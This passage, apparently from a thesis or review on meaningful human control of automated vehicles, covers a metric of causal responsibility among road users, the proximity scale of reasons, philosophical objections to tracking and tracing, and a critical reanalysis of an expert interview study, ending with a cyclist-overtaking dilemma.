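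*CARE-Drive* has no control condition with a list of the same length but different content, which would help show whether the model responded to the reasons themselves. The list may simply have made the model more willing to break a traffic rule, because it presented legality as one consideration among several. Suryana and colleagues also stress that the test measures the model's behaviour, not its internal reasoning.

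### Measuring how road users restrict one another

All the methods so far start from people's reasons, but another group at Delft starts from road users' movements. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2023) proposes that one road user is causally responsible for another's movements to the extent that the first takes away the second's safe options. Causal responsibility means only that someone's action contributed to what happened, whereas blame also depends on what the person knew and intended.

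The metric compares what a road user did with what others would normally expect her to do, which George and colleagues call her *move de rigueur*. Let *V* be the number of safe actions that *j* has left after *i*'s actual move, and let *V*\* be the number she would have had if *i* had made the expected move. The responsibility of *i* for *j*'s movements is then

*FeAR* = (*V*\* − *V*) / *V*\*

*FeAR* stands for feasible action-space reduction, and George and colleagues limit it to values between −1 and 1. In their first version, road users on a grid can stay put or move up to four squares in any of four directions. In one example, two road users share a lane and the expected move is to stay put. If the first stays put, the second has six safe moves. If the first moves one square closer, the second has five, and FeAR is (6 − 5)/6 = 0.17. If the first moves one square away, the second has seven,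 and FeAR is −0.17. A value of 1 means the first has left the second no safe moves. George and colleagues call positive values assertive and negative values courteous.

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) extends the metric from movement in squares to the continuous movement of real road users. An action is now an acceleration with a given strength and direction. The software divides all possible accelerations into small blocks, checks which blocks lead to a collision within a short period, and adds up the sizes of the safe ones. The formula is the same as before, except that it uses sizes instead of counts.

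In George and colleagues' main example, a robot makes a U-turn across the path of a pedestrian, who slows down to let it through. The expected move for both is to keep the same speed and direction. The robot's turn removes 30 per cent of the pedestrian's safe actions, so its score towards her is 0.3. By slowing down, she gives the robot 10 per cent more safe actions, so her score towards it is −0.1. A second measure compares the safe actions she has left with those she would have had if the robot had made its expected move. It comes to 0.7, which they interpret as her reduced responsibility for her own path.

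The metric sometimes contradicts intuition. Where two paths cross, speeding up can clear the way sooner, although people tend to blame whoever speeds up. In one such example, a road user who accelerates has a score of −0.2 towards the other. If she slows down instead, her score is 0.1, because she blocks more of the other's options. In another example, a road user accelerates into one in front who is gently slowing down. The one behind has a score of 0.5 towards the one in front, who has a score of 0.2 in return. George and colleagues suggest that such figures could help to divide the cost of damage, which may differ between the vehicles.

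The model has a serious weakness when two road users each do enough to cause the harm alone. If two accelerate from opposite sides towards a third who is standing still, she has no safe action left. But if either had made the expected move, the other would still have hit her, so both get a score of 0 even though together they trapped her. George and colleagues concede that such cases need a theory of group responsibility. Their calculations also leave out how the situation arose and treat road users as points that can accelerate in any direction, which suits pedestrians better than cars.

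The scores depend heavily on the expected move. When one road user met two others head-on, swerving right counted as courteous if everyone was expected to hold their course, but as assertive if everyone was expected to move left. Since laws and customs largely determine what people expect on the road, distant normative actors influence the scores but are not scored themselves. George and colleagues regard choosing acceptable expected moves as an open problem that will require several disciplines and public participation.

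The metric and the proximity scale therefore cover different parties. The metric can compare road users who are physically present, human or machine, but it leaves out designers and legislators. In the Tempe crash, it could measure how far the Uber vehicle restricted Elaine Herzberg's safe options, and how far she restricted the vehicle's. The result would depend on whether the car was expected to slow down or she was expected to wait at the roadside. The metric would not include Uber's decision to use a single safety driver, because the managers who made it were not on the road.

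## Whether proximity settles who is responsible

The proximity scale helps to identify whose reasons an automated vehicle responds to. It orders those reasons but does not measure blame, so any conclusion about responsibility needs a further argument. This includes the conclusions that these people are responsible for what the vehicle does and that the people with the closest reasons are the most responsible.

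### From tracking to responsibility

The argument that connects the two has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The vehicle tracks the reasons of certain people.
2. People whose reasons a vehicle tracks share control of it.
3. People who share control of a vehicle share responsibility for what it does.
4. These people therefore share responsibility for what the vehicle does.

The Delft papers assert both general premises, though not always together. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that identifying whose reasons a system responds to helps determine who controls it, and to what extent. Santoni de Sio and colleagues infer responsibility from control when they write that people and institutions should remain "in control of, and thus morally responsible for" driving in mixed traffic. The 2018 paper on truck platoons links tracking directly to responsibility, holding drivers responsible for what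 a truck does to the extent that the truck responds to their intentions.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues also hold that the better someone meets the tracking and tracing conditions, the more suitable a candidate she is for responsibility. In their view, philosophical, cultural and social questions outside the theory determine how much control she needs before others may hold her responsible, and how much responsibility she then has. So even if every premise is true, the argument can be used only to identify candidates, not to determine how much responsibility each of them has.

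Proximity could determine the missing shares of responsibility only with another premise, such as "the closer a person's reasons, the greater her responsibility". The Tempe crash is a counterexample to this premise, which would make the operator more responsible than Uber simply because the operator was in the car, even though Uber had decided that nobody else would be there to watch the road. The reverse premise, that distant people are more responsible because they constrain everyone else, is no better, because it would make the public more responsible than an operator who was watching a video.

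### Being tracked without being responsible

Suppose an automated vehicle stops for a pedestrian at a zebra crossing and would have driven on if she had stayed on the pavement, so it tracks her reason to cross. A lorry driver following too closely then hits the vehicle from behind. The pedestrian had the most proximal reason for the vehicle to stop, yet she is not responsible for the collision. She was entitled to cross, she does not operate the vehicle and she probably does not know how hard it brakes.

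A defender of the argument could reply that the pedestrian does not share control. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe tracking as a relation between a system and its "designated controller(s)", and nobody has designated her. This answers the example, but it means that tracking cannot identify the controllers. Someone has to designate them first, and tracking can then show whether they have the control they are supposed to have.

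If the pedestrian knew that automated vehicles brake reliably and stepped out as a prank, her responsibility would change because of what she knew and intended. The vehicle would track her reason no better than before, and her reason would be no closer to the vehicle's behaviour.

A system can also do what its user tells it to without the user being responsible for the harm it causes. Tiebosch (2024), in *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, imagines a man called Mark who tells a medical system to diagnose a patient. The system does as he asks, but the diagnosis is wrong and the treatment makes the patient worse. If Mark has no medical training and does not know how the system works, the law might still hold him liable, but it is hard to see him as morally responsible. A ten-year-old who enters her school's address in a level 4 vehicle is in a similar position. The vehicle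 carries out her plan reliably, but nobody would blame her if it hit a cyclist on the way.

Conversely, people can be responsible for a vehicle that fails to track their reasons. In most crashes, the vehicle does something that nobody wanted. An engineer who wrote faulty braking code wanted the vehicle to brake, and she may have to answer for its failure to do so. If people could be responsible only when the vehicle tracked their reasons, she would escape responsibility because her code was faulty.

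### Can society be responsible?

Santoni de Sio and colleagues include "supra-individual agencies" as well as individuals on the scale, and the most distant agent is society as a whole. A society can have reasons in a loose sense, for example if most of its members and laws favour safe streets. But responsibility seems to require more, because a responsible agent has to be able to consider reasons, make a decision and answer for it afterwards.

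A company or a road authority can arguably do all three. It has procedures for making decisions, and it can explain those decisions, pay compensation and change its rules. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes the organisation itself responsible or only its members. Society has no comparable procedures, and nobody can call it to a hearing. It also cannot satisfy the tracing condition, because society does not understand how a driving system works, although particular officials may.

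Society's reasons can still affect other people's responsibility. The public interest in safe streets was a reason for Arizona's officials to supervise Uber's tests more closely. If the officials ignored that interest, they are answerable for doing so, but the public is not guilty just because the interest was its own.

### When many people contribute

The Tempe crash has many candidates for responsibility. Kozlovski points out that several of them might be responsible, yet none seems to meet the usual conditions of knowledge and control.

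The proximity scale could make this worse, because it helps investigators find people they might otherwise overlook, and each additional contributor reduces the others' shares of control. Suppose someone is to blame for a death only if she had at least a fifth of the control over it, and ten people each had a tenth. Then nobody is to blame, even though the ten together had all the control.

This result depends on treating responsibility as a fixed quantity that people divide among themselves. Compensation is divided this way, which is why the jury in Miami could assign Tesla 33 per cent, but blame need not be. If two mechanics each had a duty to check a car's brakes and neither did, both can be fully to blame.

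Baum and colleagues take a similar view of AI agents. The person who delegates a task to an agent has to set suitable limits for it, the organisation that deploys it has to assign a competent overseer, and the company that supplies it has to make it possible to oversee. These obligations all apply at once, so when harm occurs, several parties are responsible rather than none. Similarly, the operator's obligation to watch the road did not reduce Uber's obligation to test safely.

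Baum and colleagues mainly discuss answerability, which they distinguish from blame. An answerable person owes others an explanation and a justification, whether or not she was at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. On this view, a manufacturer would have to answer for how its vehicles pass cyclists even if no engineer could have foreseen a particular crash. But even if many people are answerable for a crash, they may all be able to justify what they did, which would leave no one to blame.

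### What tracing adds

The tracing condition is meant to identify someone fit to be responsible because she understands both the system and her own responsibility for it. The pedestrian, Mark and the ten-year-old all fail it. Santoni de Sio and colleagues leave open whether the person who satisfies tracing must also be someone whose reasons the system tracks. A vehicle might track the legislature's reasons, for example, while only its engineers understand it well enough to be responsible for it.

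Calvert and colleagues apply the condition to three crashes: the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, the Tempe crash, and one in May 2018 in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, slightly injuring its driver. In Tempe, the vehicle detected Elaine Herzberg six seconds before impact, and with 1.3 seconds left it determined that emergency braking was necessary. But emergency braking was disabled and the vehicle was not designed to warn the operator to brake, so Herzberg's safety depended on the operator noticing the danger unaided.

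The table summarises how drivers and designers fare in this analysis.

| | Understands the system | Recognises own responsibility | Satisfies tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Doubtful, because they cannot judge how well they would react | They should | No |
| Designers and manufacturers | Yes, since they describe its limits to customers | Only to a limited extent | No |

Understanding here includes practical ability as well as knowledge. Calvert and colleagues cite evidence that people are poor at supervising automation for long periods, so a driver may accept her responsibility and still be unable to fulfil it. They point out that someone who should be in control may not be, and may not even be able to be. Madeleine Elish calls the resulting position the "moral crumple zone", in which people take the blame for something they could not control.

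The verdict on designers is less convincing. Calvert and colleagues infer from companies' disclaimers that designers do not fully see themselves as responsible. But a company has little reason to write a disclaimer unless it expects others to hold it responsible. And if failing the tracing condition freed a company from responsibility, the company could avoid responsibility just by denying it.

This problem disappears if tracing is a standard that people must meet before a vehicle goes on the road. If they fail to meet it, control was missing, and whoever should have ensured control may be to blame. In Europe, this could include the authorities that approve vehicle designs, which Calvert and colleagues also mention as candidates for tracing.

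### The evaluation cascade table

Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a table for scoring how well a system satisfies the tracing condition. An assessor gives each person or other agent involved a score of up to 5 on a six-point scale for each of four aspects:

- **A:** operational control of the vehicle;
- **B:** involvement of a human agent;
- **C:** the agent's ability to understand and use the system;
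- **D:** the agent's ability to understand her moral responsibility for it.

Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the highest scores that anyone receives for the four aspects. The table turns them into "critical scores" *K*:

*K*(A) = *a*

*K*(B) = the lower of *K*(A) and *b*

*K*(C) = the lower of *K*(B) and *c*

*K*(D) = the lower of *K*(C) and *d*

*K*(D) is the final score. A low score for an early aspect therefore caps every later score, and a high score elsewhere cannot make up for it. This avoids the problem with the 2020 control score, which added the tracking and tracing scores together.

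In one use case, researchers applied the table to a dual-mode vehicle.

| Aspect | Critical score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A: operational control | 5 |
| B: human involvement | 4 |
| C: understanding and use of the system | 2 |
| D: understanding of moral responsibility | 2 |

The good score for operational control comes from the driving software, which cannot be held responsible for a crash. The critical score falls from 4 to 2 at aspect C, which means that nobody involved, whether driver or designer, scored above 2 for understanding the system. This limited the final score to 2 at most, however well anyone understood their moral responsibility. Santoni de Sio and colleagues set no pass mark, but they treat the result as a sign of how much work designers still have to do.

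The scoring rule has a flaw that does not appear in this case. The descriptions of the aspects seem to refer to the same agent throughout, but the highest scores can come from different people. For example, one could come from a designer who understands the system perfectly but disowns responsibility for it, and another from a driver who accepts responsibility but hardly understands the system.

| | C | D | Lower of the two |
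|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Driver | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Highest score | 5 | 5 | 1 |

If A and B are also 5, the cascade gives a perfect final score of 5. Yet Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe this same division between manufacturer and driver as a failure of tracing in dual-mode vehicles. Assessors could correct the flaw by taking the lower of each person's scores for C and D, then the highest of those results, which would make the final score 1.

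Even with this correction, the score describes the system as a whole. A manufacturer or regulator can use it before a crash to identify when nobody is in a position to answer for the vehicle, but it does not settle who should answer for a crash that has happened.

### Motivating and normative reasons

In 2022, the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp raised two objections to the theory of meaningful human control. One is that the theory does not properly distinguish motivating reasons, which are the beliefs and desires that move people to act, from normative reasons, which are the facts that count in favour of an action whether or not anyone is aware of them.

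People's motivating reasons differ from their normative reasons when they make mistakes. Lucy, the driver in the fog, intends to go straight on, and her motivating reason is that she wants to get home and believes the road is clear. The wreck in her lane is a normative reason to swerve, although she cannot see it. A driver can also know all the facts but misjudge their importance. He might see a cyclist close by but not regard her safety as a reason to slow down.

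The Delft papers often explain reasons in terms of motives. Calvert and colleagues, for example, count as a reason any factor that can motivate and explain human behaviour, such as an intention or a plan. Veluwenkamp argues that this does not fit the theory's foundations. Fischer and Ravizza, from whom the theory takes its idea of control, hold that people are responsible only if they can respond to reasons. An addict with an irresistible craving acts on a motivating reason, since he wants a high and believes the drug will provide one, but he cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. Responsibility therefore depends on responding to normative reasons, and an account of control meant to support responsibility should too.

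Veluwenkamp points out that proximal and distal reasons can each be either motivating or normative. Proximal reasons might seem to be motivating and distal ones normative, because the scale runs from a driver's intentions to society's laws. The table gives an example of each of the four combinations for a driver who is about to steer right.

| | Motivating reason | Normative reason |
|---|---|---|
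| **Proximal** | She wants to steer right now because she thinks this is her exit | A cyclist is riding where the car would turn |
| **Distal** | She wants to perform well in her profession | Lower speeds would prevent deaths in her town |

A reason's place on the scale therefore does not show whether it reflects what people want or what they ought to do. A government's wish to attract technology companies is distal, but it can be a poor reason to allow a risky test. The cyclist's presence is proximal and an excellent reason not to turn. If a vehicle always favours the more distal reason, it will sometimes favour the worse one.

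Veluwenkamp still finds the proximity scale useful if engineers apply it to normative reasons. Kozlovski doubts that a vehicle should track only normative reasons. Suppose a gambling addict tells his car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. The plan is terrible, but it is not obvious that the car should refuse, whereas it clearly should refuse to drive over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge.

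One could reply that a person's right to make his own decisions is itself a normative reason, and that it supports the gambler's choice of destination but not the damage to someone else's garden. This seems right, but engineers would then have to weigh the gambler's right against his child's interests. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues have proposed limiting such questions with a "moral operational design domain", which sets explicit moral boundaries for a system, much as an ordinary operational design domain sets boundaries for roads and weather. In Kozlovski's examples, designers could forbid a vehicle to leave the road except in an emergency, and forbid it to judge its passengers' destinations.

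### Whose reason is it?

Veluwenkamp's other objection concerns the use of tracking to assign responsibility. Some reasons are agent-relative, meaning they refer to the person who has them. If I should visit a woman because she is my mother, this reason applies to me and not to a stranger. Other reasons are agent-neutral. If I should visit her because it would make someone happy, anyone who could make her equally happy has the same reason. According to classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are agent-neutral, because everyone ought to bring about as much happiness as possible.

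Veluwenkamp argues as follows:

1. A theory of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. In the Delft theory, tracking plays an important part in this.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play that part.
4. The theory is therefore incompatible with any moral view on which all normative reasons are agent-neutral.

The first premise requires that somebody be responsible and that people be able to find out who. Veluwenkamp imagines a definition on which a weapon is under meaningful human control if it always minimises casualties. This definition would not help anyone identify the person responsible for an unjust killing, however admirable its goal.

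A vehicle that brakes for a child illustrates the third premise. If the reason to save the child applies equally to the passenger, the designer, the regulator and everyone else, the vehicle's response to that reason does not identify any one of them as responsible.

Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses. Defenders of the theory could deny that all normative reasons are agent-neutral, but they would then have to reject a popular family of moral theories. They could define tracking in terms of motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but then they could no longer rely on theories of responsibility that concern normative reasons. Or they could use only tracing, not tracking, to assign responsibility, which is the option Veluwenkamp prefers.

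Baum and colleagues defend tracking by connecting reasons with roles. They discuss a research-group leader whose AI agent handles her correspondence. As a supervisor, she has reasons to make time for her students, and as a member of her institution, she has reasons to keep unpublished work confidential. Even if these reasons rest on values that apply to everyone, she has them because of her roles, which makes them agent-relative. The same idea could apply to vehicles. Everyone has a reason to prevent crashes, but a manufacturer has a particular obligation to test its software, and a regulator has a particular obligation to check that the tests are adequate.

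Baum and colleagues accept that their reply works only where somebody occupies a suitable role. Their reply also makes the role more important than the tracking. Suppose two identical vehicles brake equally well for children, but one is in a country that makes the manufacturer responsible for how it drives, and the other is in a country that makes the owner responsible. Different people are then responsible for the vehicles, even though both vehicles respond to the same facts in the same way. We can tell from tracking whether a vehicle does what the role requires, but not who has the role. In practice, this is quite close to Veluwenkamp's preferred solution, because on both views something other than tracking settles who is responsible.

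### When reasons do not settle the choice

Kozlovski's objection would remain even if everyone agreed on whose reasons count. Sometimes the reasons for two options make neither one better, but do not make them equally good either. He calls this reasons underdetermination. Joseph Raz gave the example of choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. One sign that the careers are not equally good is that a slightly higher salary for lawyers would not settle the choice, although it would break a tie.

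Underdetermination arises when comparing the options leaves the choice open. It is not simply a lack of information or computing power, and it does not always arise when two options lack a common unit of measurement. Justice has no unit, for example, but an immigration policy that rejects people because of their names is clearly less just than one with fair quotas.

Reasons that leave a choice open are a problem for tracking, which relies on weighing reasons to decide what a system should do. Restricting the system to normative reasons does not help, since these may be the ones that leave the choice open. A moral operational design domain reduces the number of reasons, but those that remain may still not single out an option.

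Kozlovski suggests that the proximity scale could avoid underdetermination if it gave every reason a numerical "proximity value" for its importance. A system could then always calculate which reason matters most, but it would have to assume a unit of measurement that may not exist. He compares this with a commander who has to respond to a mutiny over unpaid wages and poor conditions. Negotiation and punishment balance values such as deterrence and reconciliation differently, and it would be absurd to calculate the ideal response by adding up scores.

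This criticism assumes more than Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose, because neither their relative scale nor the two-rule algorithm needs precise values. But underdetermination is still a problem for a ranking without numbers. If a designer decides that a passenger's wish to arrive on time is more distal than her wish for a smooth ride, the algorithm will favour punctuality, even though nobody has shown that it matters more.

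Kozlovski mentions two ways to handle such choices but leaves applying them to meaningful human control for future research. One is to make a vague standard precise, even if the exact line is arbitrary. A manufacturer could do this by setting the sharpest turn that counts as comfortable. The other comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that people can create a new reason for an option by committing to it. A passenger might do this by committing to a gentle driving style.

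These methods would also affect who is responsible for the result. The manufacturer would be responsible for the fixed limit, while a passenger who chose a gentle ride would have little reason to complain about arriving late. But her choice would not settle what risks the vehicle may impose on a cyclist, because the cyclist has made no such commitment.

Underdetermination affects tracing because it affects the explanations that people need to take responsibility. Kozlovski distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. A person is accountable if she is a suitable target for blame or praise, answerable if she can explain and justify what happened, and responsible in the sense of attributability if the action expresses her own values.

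He uses the example of Herbert, a manager who uses hiring software, to show how automation can undermine all three. The software is biased against Black women and recommends rejecting an applicant called April. Herbert follows the recommendation because he has good grounds to trust the software, but he cannot see how it reached its recommendation. He could not have known that he was discriminating, he cannot explain why the software recommended rejecting April, and the discrimination does not express his values. The obvious remedy is software that explains its recommendations.

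When reasons do not settle a choice, citing one of them does not justify the choice. Suppose a medical system recommends giving an organ to one patient instead of another and gives the first patient's age as the reason. If other factors favoured the second patient, the doctor cannot explain why age should have been decisive. Similarly, an automated vehicle might pass a cyclist closely and record that it did so to reduce delay. Even if that is true, the cyclist would want to know why a shorter delay was worth more than her safety and comfort.

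Kozlovski concedes that a simple explanation may be enough for accountability, where the main concern is that a decision did not rest on clearly bad reasons. Answerability requires more, including an account of the trade-offs designers built into the system. Attributability is also at risk, because a supervisor who sees several reasonable options may accept whatever the system recommends. Some theorists would have systems make no recommendation in such cases. This would not work for an automated vehicle, because staying behind the cyclist is also a choice.

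Still, underdetermination seems less damaging to tracing than to tracking. Human drivers often choose between several acceptable manoeuvres, and to answer for their choice they need only show that it was acceptable, not that it was the best. This defence is weaker for a manufacturer whose vehicles make the same choice thousands of times a day. If every vehicle in a fleet saves its passenger a few seconds by passing cyclists closely, the cyclists can fairly ask why they always bear the risk.

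## What interviews with experts found

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio built the proximity scale from theory. Suryana and colleagues asked 18 experts which reasons an automated vehicle should respond to, and regard the answers as empirical evidence for the scale.

The study has appeared in three versions: a preprint in July 2025, a journal article that December, and a chapter of Suryana's dissertation in June 2026. All three use the same interviews. The article and the chapter are almost identical, but their central finding differs from the preprint's.

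### The experts and the questions

Suryana and colleagues contacted 35 experts in seven countries, starting with professional acquaintances and then following up referrals. Eighteen agreed to an interview, 12 from universities and six from industry, in fields such as motion planning, ethics, traffic psychology and law. The list of participants includes seven experts from the Netherlands, six from the United States, four from Britain and one from Israel, although the article describes the interviewees as coming from seven countries.

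The interviews took place online and lasted 45 to 60 minutes. After a question about their work, the experts answered three open questions about what an automated vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, which moral aspects it should consider, and how these might affect the plan. They then watched a video of a car behind a cyclist and answered further questions about it.

The researchers split the answers to the open questions into separate statements. For each statement, they recorded what the vehicle should do, the reason for doing it, the person or group associated with the reason, and the level of the reason. For example, if an expert said that a vehicle should slow down near pedestrians, slowing down was the behaviour and keeping pedestrians safe was the reason. When an expert gave no explicit reason, the researchers inferred one from the context. They then grouped similar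 reasons into categories.

### Thirteen categories of reasons

The table lists the 13 categories under their later names, with the levels at which the experts mentioned them.

| Category | Example | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Rule compliance | Obey traffic signals | Normative, tactical, operational |
| Social appropriateness | Drive politely and without threatening anyone | Normative, tactical |
| Environmental impact | Keep traffic flowing to reduce emissions | Normative, strategic |
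| Fairness | Give rich and poor users the same protection | Normative, strategic, tactical |
| Efficiency | Avoid needless hesitation | Strategic, tactical |
| Acceptance | Drive in a way that passengers find comfortable enough to keep using | Strategic, tactical |
| Cultural adaptation | Give way as local people expect | Normative, strategic, tactical |
| Safety | Leave more room where something blocks the view | All four |
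| Interaction management | Slow down visibly so that pedestrians know they can cross | Normative, strategic, tactical |
| Comfort | Avoid harsh braking | Strategic, tactical |
| Continuous control | Keep monitoring the traffic on quiet stretches | Operational |
| Control transition | Warn the driver in good time before she has to take over | Operational |
| Vigilance and readiness | Do not rely on the driver staying alert | Operational |

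Some of the experts' examples show how much these reasons depend on place. A social scientist pointed out that Dutch cyclists usually keep going unless a pedestrian clearly commits to crossing, whereas people in California might consider this improper or even immoral. A vehicle that followed only the rule "do not harm" would not account for this difference.

One expert, an American safety consultant, did not always give the law the same priority. The consultant wanted vehicles to obey the law at roundabouts even where local drivers ignore it, but thought a vehicle should sometimes match the speed of the surrounding traffic instead of the posted limit, because this can be safer.

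The list is probably incomplete. No new category emerged in the last four interviews, and Suryana and colleagues take this as a sign that they had found the main ones. However, five of the 13 categories each came from a single expert's answers to the open questions, so a few more interviews might well have added others. The researchers also say that the list is not exhaustive, and that a level missing from a category means only that nobody mentioned it.

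### Which people went with which level

In the preprint, Suryana and colleagues report that normative reasons were mostly associated with distant actors, such as policymakers, the general public and local communities. Tactical and operational reasons were associated with people closer to the vehicle, such as road users and occupants. Designers appeared at every level, from building values into the vehicle to programming its controls.

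The later versions keep the first part of this finding but change the rest. Suryana groups designers with occupants as people close to the vehicle's operation whose reasons are strategic, tactical or operational. Road users, including vulnerable ones such as pedestrians and cyclists, replace designers as the people who appear at every level.

Readers can check both claims against the article's table of results, which lists the people associated with each category at each level. The tally below shows how many categories each group appears in. A category can involve several groups, so the columns can add up to more than the number of categories.

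| Group | Normative (7 categories) | Strategic (8) | Tactical (9) | Operational (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers and regulators | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General public | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Local communities | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Designers | 3 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Occupants | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Road users, including vulnerable ones | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

The tally supports the claim about distant actors, since lawmakers, the public and communities appear only at the normative level. It contradicts both claims about who appears at every level, because designers are missing from the tactical level and road users from the operational level. Operational reasons were linked mainly to designers, who appear in all five categories, while occupants appear in two.

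The later claim about road users is based on a figure, which may explain the mismatch. The figure shows the people a category's reasons refer to, while the table shows the people associated with the vehicle's behaviour. For instance, the article says continuous monitoring keeps other road users safe, but the table lists only designers for it.

The table's entries also seem to differ in meaning. One expert said that designers should provide a fallback instead of blaming inattentive users, and the table assigns this to the public and road users, who benefit from it. Another said that the vehicle should monitor traffic continuously, and the table assigns this to designers, who have to implement it. Tracking concerns the people whose reasons the vehicle should respond to, rather than those who benefit or those who have to act.

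This probably explains why designers are missing from the tactical level. Someone has to program how much room a vehicle leaves for a cyclist, as well as how it brakes.

### Did the coding produce the pattern?

The researchers took the four levels from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio and defined them before coding the interview answers. Their guide describes normative reasons as "typically shaped by institutions or broader societal expectations". It says that strategic reasons usually belong to the driver as planner, and that the vehicle or a human driver carries out operational ones.

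When the coders chose a reason's level, they also considered who held the reason. Suppose an expert says that vehicles should reduce emissions because the public cares about the environment. A coder following the guide would call this reason normative, because it is general and the public is a distant group. The finding that normative reasons are associated with the public is circular, because the definition of the level already included that link.

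In the preprint, Suryana and colleagues say that both the 13 categories and their levels emerged "inductively" from the interviews. They correct this in the later versions, saying that the categories emerged from the interviews but the levels came from the existing framework.

The circularity doesn't explain all the results. The guide suggests that drivers would appear at the strategic level, but designers appear in six of the eight strategic categories and occupants in only three. The guide doesn't mention designers at the operational level either, but they appear in all five operational categories. These results are more informative because they don't follow from the definitions.

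The operational results come from only three experts, and one of them, a traffic psychologist, contributed to three of the five categories. The choice of questions may partly explain why so few experts contributed. Interviewers asked about planning a manoeuvre, which is a tactical matter, and then about morality, but did not ask directly about steering or braking.

The study also mixes motivating and normative reasons, which Veluwenkamp distinguishes. Suryana and colleagues say they mean only normative reasons, but their coding guide defines the levels in terms of "motivations" and "intentions". The interviews therefore show which considerations experts find relevant, but not whether they are all good reasons.

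### How well the coders agreed

The preprint says only that the coders discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The later versions add a measure of how often they agreed before the discussion, Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Here *p* is the share of statements on which two coders agreed, and *c* is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

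One pair of coders agreed well on normative reasons (kappa = 0.77), and another pair had a kappa of 0.62 for tactical reasons. Agreement was much lower for strategic reasons (0.11 to 0.22), and it was hardly better than chance for operational reasons (0.00 to 0.18).

A low kappa can be misleading when a label is rare. Suppose two coders each call five out of 100 statements operational, but agree on only one of those. They agree on 92 statements, including 91 that neither labels operational. Chance would produce agreement on 90.5 per cent, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. The coders could therefore have agreed about most statements and still had a low kappa. But in this example, when one coder called a statement operational, the other usually did not.

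This weakens the findings about designers. The coders agreed most about normative reasons, where the coding guide largely predicted the result, and least about strategic and operational reasons, where the results went beyond the guide. The researchers reached a single set of labels by discussing the disagreements, but other coders might have chosen different ones.

The published dataset, *processed data from expert interviews on reasons and principles* (2025), includes the lists of reasons and the agreement figures, so other researchers can check some of the findings. It leaves out the recordings for ethical and legal reasons, so nobody outside the team can recode the interviews.

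Another limitation is that none of the 18 experts took part as a legislator, a regulator or a representative of a local community. The normative reasons the study links to these groups are therefore what researchers, engineers and consultants think the groups want or should want. Policymakers might have mentioned liability, enforcement or cost, none of which is among the 13 categories. The experts also spoke for passengers and cyclists, although most of them have presumably been both. Suryana warns that the results reflect mainly Western norms, and suggests including regulators, insurers and urban planners in future studies.

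### The cyclist and the double yellow line

The second part of the interview presented a conflict. A passenger in an automated vehicle has an important meeting and will arrive on time, in 20 minutes, if the vehicle keeps its speed. The vehicle comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half that speed. Solid double yellow lines prohibit crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty at the moment, and no safe passing zone is visible.

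The passenger's delay depends on how long the vehicle stays behind the cyclist. At half speed, each minute of following delays her by 30 seconds. If the cyclist turns off after four minutes, she loses two minutes, but if he rides all the way to her office, she loses 20. The description gives no indication of which is more likely.

Suryana and colleagues first asked what the people in the scene would do and deliberately did not ask what the vehicle should do. Some experts predicted that the vehicle would stay behind the cyclist, mainly because its makers would have programmed it to obey the law or avoid risk. Others predicted that it would overtake, but five of them expected the human driver to take over for this. A British consultant expected the vehicle to overtake by itself because British law allows drivers to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 miles an hour in this situation. So the experts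 did not all assume the same vehicle or the same law.

Several of the 18 experts also volunteered an opinion about what the vehicle should do. Only one, the sole specialist in the law on automated vehicles, said that it should stay behind the cyclist. The article cites six who said that it should overtake, even if this meant crossing the lines. A few others thought that crossing could be justified but did not say that the vehicle should do it.

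The supporters of overtaking cited the passenger's hurry, but also said that a cyclist may feel stressed with a car close behind, that other drivers may become frustrated, and that slow traffic can increase emissions and create new risks. One of them, a human factors researcher, had earlier said that vehicles should follow traffic rules even when it is unclear what morality requires, but favoured breaking one in this case.

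### What the two-rule algorithm would do

The questionnaire describes three manoeuvres and specifies whose intentions each one respects. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's algorithm, in which more distal reasons block conflicting proximal ones, gives a surprising result here.

| Manoeuvre | Cyclist: a safe distance | Policymaker: everyone stays in lane | Passenger: arriving on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | Yes | Yes | No |
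| Pass within the lane | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pass in the opposite lane | Yes | No | Yes |

The policymaker's reason is the most distal because it is a traffic rule. The passenger's plan to arrive on time is strategic, and the cyclist's wish for a safe distance is tactical. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. The traffic rule rules out passing in the opposite lane.
2. The passenger's plan does not conflict with the rule, because the vehicle can still pass within its lane if there is just enough room.
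3. The cyclist's wish for distance conflicts with the passenger's more distal plan, so the algorithm blocks it.
4. The passenger's plan is the most proximal reason left, so the vehicle squeezes past the cyclist.

Nobody would want this result, and adding a norm against endangering cyclists avoids it. This norm is as distal as the traffic rule and rules out the close pass, so the vehicle stays behind. The algorithm's choice now matches the legal specialist's but not that of the six experts who favoured overtaking.

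Another change, treating safety as the distal reason and the lines as only a means to it, produces the experts' preferred manoeuvre. In the questionnaire, the policymaker wants everyone to stay in lane "for everyone's safety". Crossing the lines need not conflict with safety when the road ahead is clear, so the vehicle may then overtake in the opposite lane.

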